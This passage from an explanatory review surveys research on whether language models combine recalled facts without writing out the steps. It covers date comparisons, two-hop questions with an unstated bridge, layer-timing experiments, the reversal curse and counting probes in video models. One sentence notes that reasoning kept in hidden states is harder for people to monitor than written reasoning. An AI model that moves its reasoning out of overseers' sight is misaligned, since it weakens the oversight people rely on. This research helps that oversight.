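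On this account, GPT-4 can state a date exactly but compares people using only a rough idea of when they lived, which could come from many things, such as their occupation or the style of their name. The drop on the 1900–1910 group is harder to explain if GPT-4 retrieved exact dates for some pairs and guessed on the rest. To score 71% that way, it would need exact dates for about two fifths of the pairs. Closeness in age wouldn't matter for those pairs, so it should also have scored near 70% on the 1900–1910 group.

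Allen-Zhu and Li show several conversations in which GPT-4 got a comparison wrong when it answered directly but got it right when it stated both dates first. They give no overall score for written answers. They also note that GPT-4 could tell, without writing down the sum, whether two small numbers in the prompt added up to an even number. So it could do a simple calculation without writing it out when it didn't have to recall the numbers first.

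### When one fact leads to another

To compare two people, a model can recall the two facts it needs in parallel. A two-hop question is harder because the model needs the first fact to find the second. For example, to answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the model has to recall 1984 and then use it to find the host. Researchers call the unstated middle value, here 1984, the bridge.

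A model can answer that question without the year, because many texts mention Scarlett Johansson and the United States together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They kept only the 7,232 questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They scored each model only on questions whose two halves it could answer separately, and excluded any it got right with the starting point removed.

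| Unstated middle step | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions require the model to recall a year as an intermediate step. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly. Removing shortcuts also lowered the scores, which averaged about three times as high on a similar set of questions that still allowed them.

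Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better when the intermediate answer is a country because they see facts about a country together, or already combined, more often during training. Another reason may be that years require more precision. A country is a category, and Barenholtz's results suggest that hidden states separate countries well. A year has to be exactly right, because the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature changes every year and an intermediate answer of 1983 instead of 1984 gives the wrong person. A rough idea of when someone was born can help a model decide who is older, but it isn't enough to identify the winner.

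The researchers also tested whether the bridge forms at all. They took Mistral 7B's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into a different prompt, and checked whether the model then produced "1984". The model produced the bridge more often for countries than for years. Some failures with years may therefore happen before timing matters, because the year never forms where it is needed to answer the question. A probe fitted at the person's name could still find a year there.

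### Too late, or in the wrong form

In other cases, the model works out the bridge, but only after passing the layers that could use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that the lower layers usually work out the bridge and the upper layers then use it to find the answer. If the first step finishes in too high a layer, the remaining layers may no longer contain the second fact.

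Researchers tested this by feeding a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the intermediate value. This often recovered the correct answer, so most of the information was evidently present, but the model had run out of layers in which to use it. Having a model write out the intermediate value has a similar effect, because the written value is processed again from the first layer.

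The order of the layers can't fully explain this failure. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training included worked two-hop questions about 450 families, and the test used 243 others. All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing. When they had to answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

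Having some facts in the wrong layers does not seem to be the only problem. If it were, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50% rather than about chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed at about chance. They then rewarded the model for forming the bridge at layer 10, and it learned to do this for the families it trained on but not for the others.

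One proposed explanation is that a model may represent a name differently as an output than as an input. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to take "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't require the network to represent "Hay" the same way in both cases, so the second lookup may not be able to use the result of the first. If the model writes "Hay", the name becomes an ordinary input and the mismatch disappears.

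A smaller experiment supports this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts linking arbitrary entities. It learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared as a second step in training. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned the fact.

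By layer 5, the model had correctly formed the bridge in both cases. To check that the bridge took a consistent form, the researchers replaced it with the hidden state for the same entity from a different question, and late in training the model usually still answered correctly. The failure was in the upper layers, which had never been trained to look up a fact from a bridge. When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to learn to output it.

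The researchers tried two remedies. They trained the upper layers on single facts presented as hidden states, which substantially improved the answers that had been failing. They also made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the text through the model twice. The second run could then look up facts the same way as the first, and the model became accurate on every kind of two-hop question. This evidence is limited because the model had only eight layers and its world consisted of a few arbitrary symbols, although the paper reports that the approach also works on real-world text.

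Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from the way they add facts to models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the bridge's lateness to fine-tuning, the extra training that Balesni and colleagues used to teach models invented facts. It proposes training the model to write each new fact in the form that the second step reads. For Qwen2.5, one accuracy measure was 0.57–0.59 when the two forms matched only where the second step starts reading, and 0.62–0.71 when they matched where it finishes. Lateness and form are therefore connected, because the bridge can drift away from a usable form as it moves up the layers.

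Models may not answer every question one hop at a time, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that they can sometimes recall later facts in the chain directly, which it likens to intuition. If so, finding a bridge in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model needed it.

None of these experiments used comparisons, but the form of the recalled information could be a problem there too. To state a birth year, the upper layers have to turn that information into the digits 1, 9, 8 and 5, whereas comparing two years requires values they can subtract. A hidden state that lets the model state a year may therefore not let it compare that year with another.

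### Is the limit built in?

Language models do sometimes combine separate facts when they answer directly. The strongest evidence comes from another experiment by Balesni and colleagues, who taught Llama 3 8B new facts about fictional people that connect to real things. For instance, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. No text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, yet the model got about 20% of these questions right without writing anything before its answer.

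That is well above chance. The model could answer only about 65% of the questions about the real things themselves, so it combined the facts in about 30% of the cases where it could have. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one invented fact works when two don't, though two could work if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Ordinary training can also produce the ability. Yang and colleagues had access to all of OLMo 7B's training text, so they could check that a question's starting point and answer never appeared together. Of 110 questions, the model answered 13 correctly at some point during training, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts first. Balesni and colleagues also cite research that found both two-hop pathways and shortcuts that skip the middle step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

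The architecture allows a model to use a recalled date without writing it out, but ordinary text seems to teach this slowly. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and removed the need for recall by putting the facts in the prompt. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three.

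Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Almost every model scored within five points of that, although the same models found a directly stated year at least 99% of the time. The only exceptions were the standard 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which scored about 50%, as they would if they worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

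These models were trained only to predict text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training, so that a model learns to combine facts while it is still acquiring them. His result also makes it harder to blame the failures on how models store birth years, because the years were in the prompt and most models still could not follow one link between two people.

The scores don't show how well the best current models do. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the GPT-4 of 2023, and the strongest models that Yang and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues tested came out in 2024. In Balesni and colleagues' test on real facts, the gap between direct and written answers seemed to narrow as models got larger, though some of that progress could be because larger models had memorised more of the answers. Whether models can reason without writing out the steps matters to Balesni and colleagues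 because people can monitor reasoning that a model has to write down, but can't easily monitor reasoning that stays in its hidden states.

### What writing can't fix

Written steps help only if the model can produce the first one. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a person's birth date, but when given all the facts about a person and asked for the name, they almost never gave the right one. The biographies always started with the name, so the models had learned to recall the date from the name but not the reverse. GPT-4 had the same weakness with novels. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

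Writing out the steps can get around this when the text is labelled. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the text with that number. Most novels have no comparable labels.

The second step, computing with the recalled facts, may need practice too. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on 10,000 people, it wrote the correct subject 82.5% of the time, so it would have had both subjects right for about 68% of pairs. But it gave the correct difference in luckiness for only 21.6% of pairs. With 50,000 people, that figure rose to 98.4%.

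Sometimes a model loses the value at the last step, between its final hidden state and the number it outputs. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) found this in models that answer questions about video. The researchers showed two of these models short clips of an action repeated 1 to 20 times and asked for the count. They also used 1,000 clips with known counts to fit a linear probe to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer.

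| Model and clips | Average error, model's answer | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise videos | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise videos | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, simple animations | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, simple animations | 7.77 | 0.59 |

The counts were evenly spread, so always answering 10 would give an average error of 5. The models' average error was larger in three of the four cases, and their answers clustered around a few numbers whatever the true count. The probe was nearly exact on the animations, and it couldn't have inferred the count from a clip's length because every animation lasted four seconds.

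Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the fault lies in the output stage because, like the probe, it is a linear formula that reads the same hidden state. The comparison isn't quite even, since they fitted the probe to this exact task and the output stage has to serve every kind of text. But the result rules out the explanations that worked for dates, because the count had reached the right token and the last layer, and the model still reported a different number. Asking for the count before the answer would not help, because the count is the answer, but having the model write a running tally as it goes through the repetitions might.
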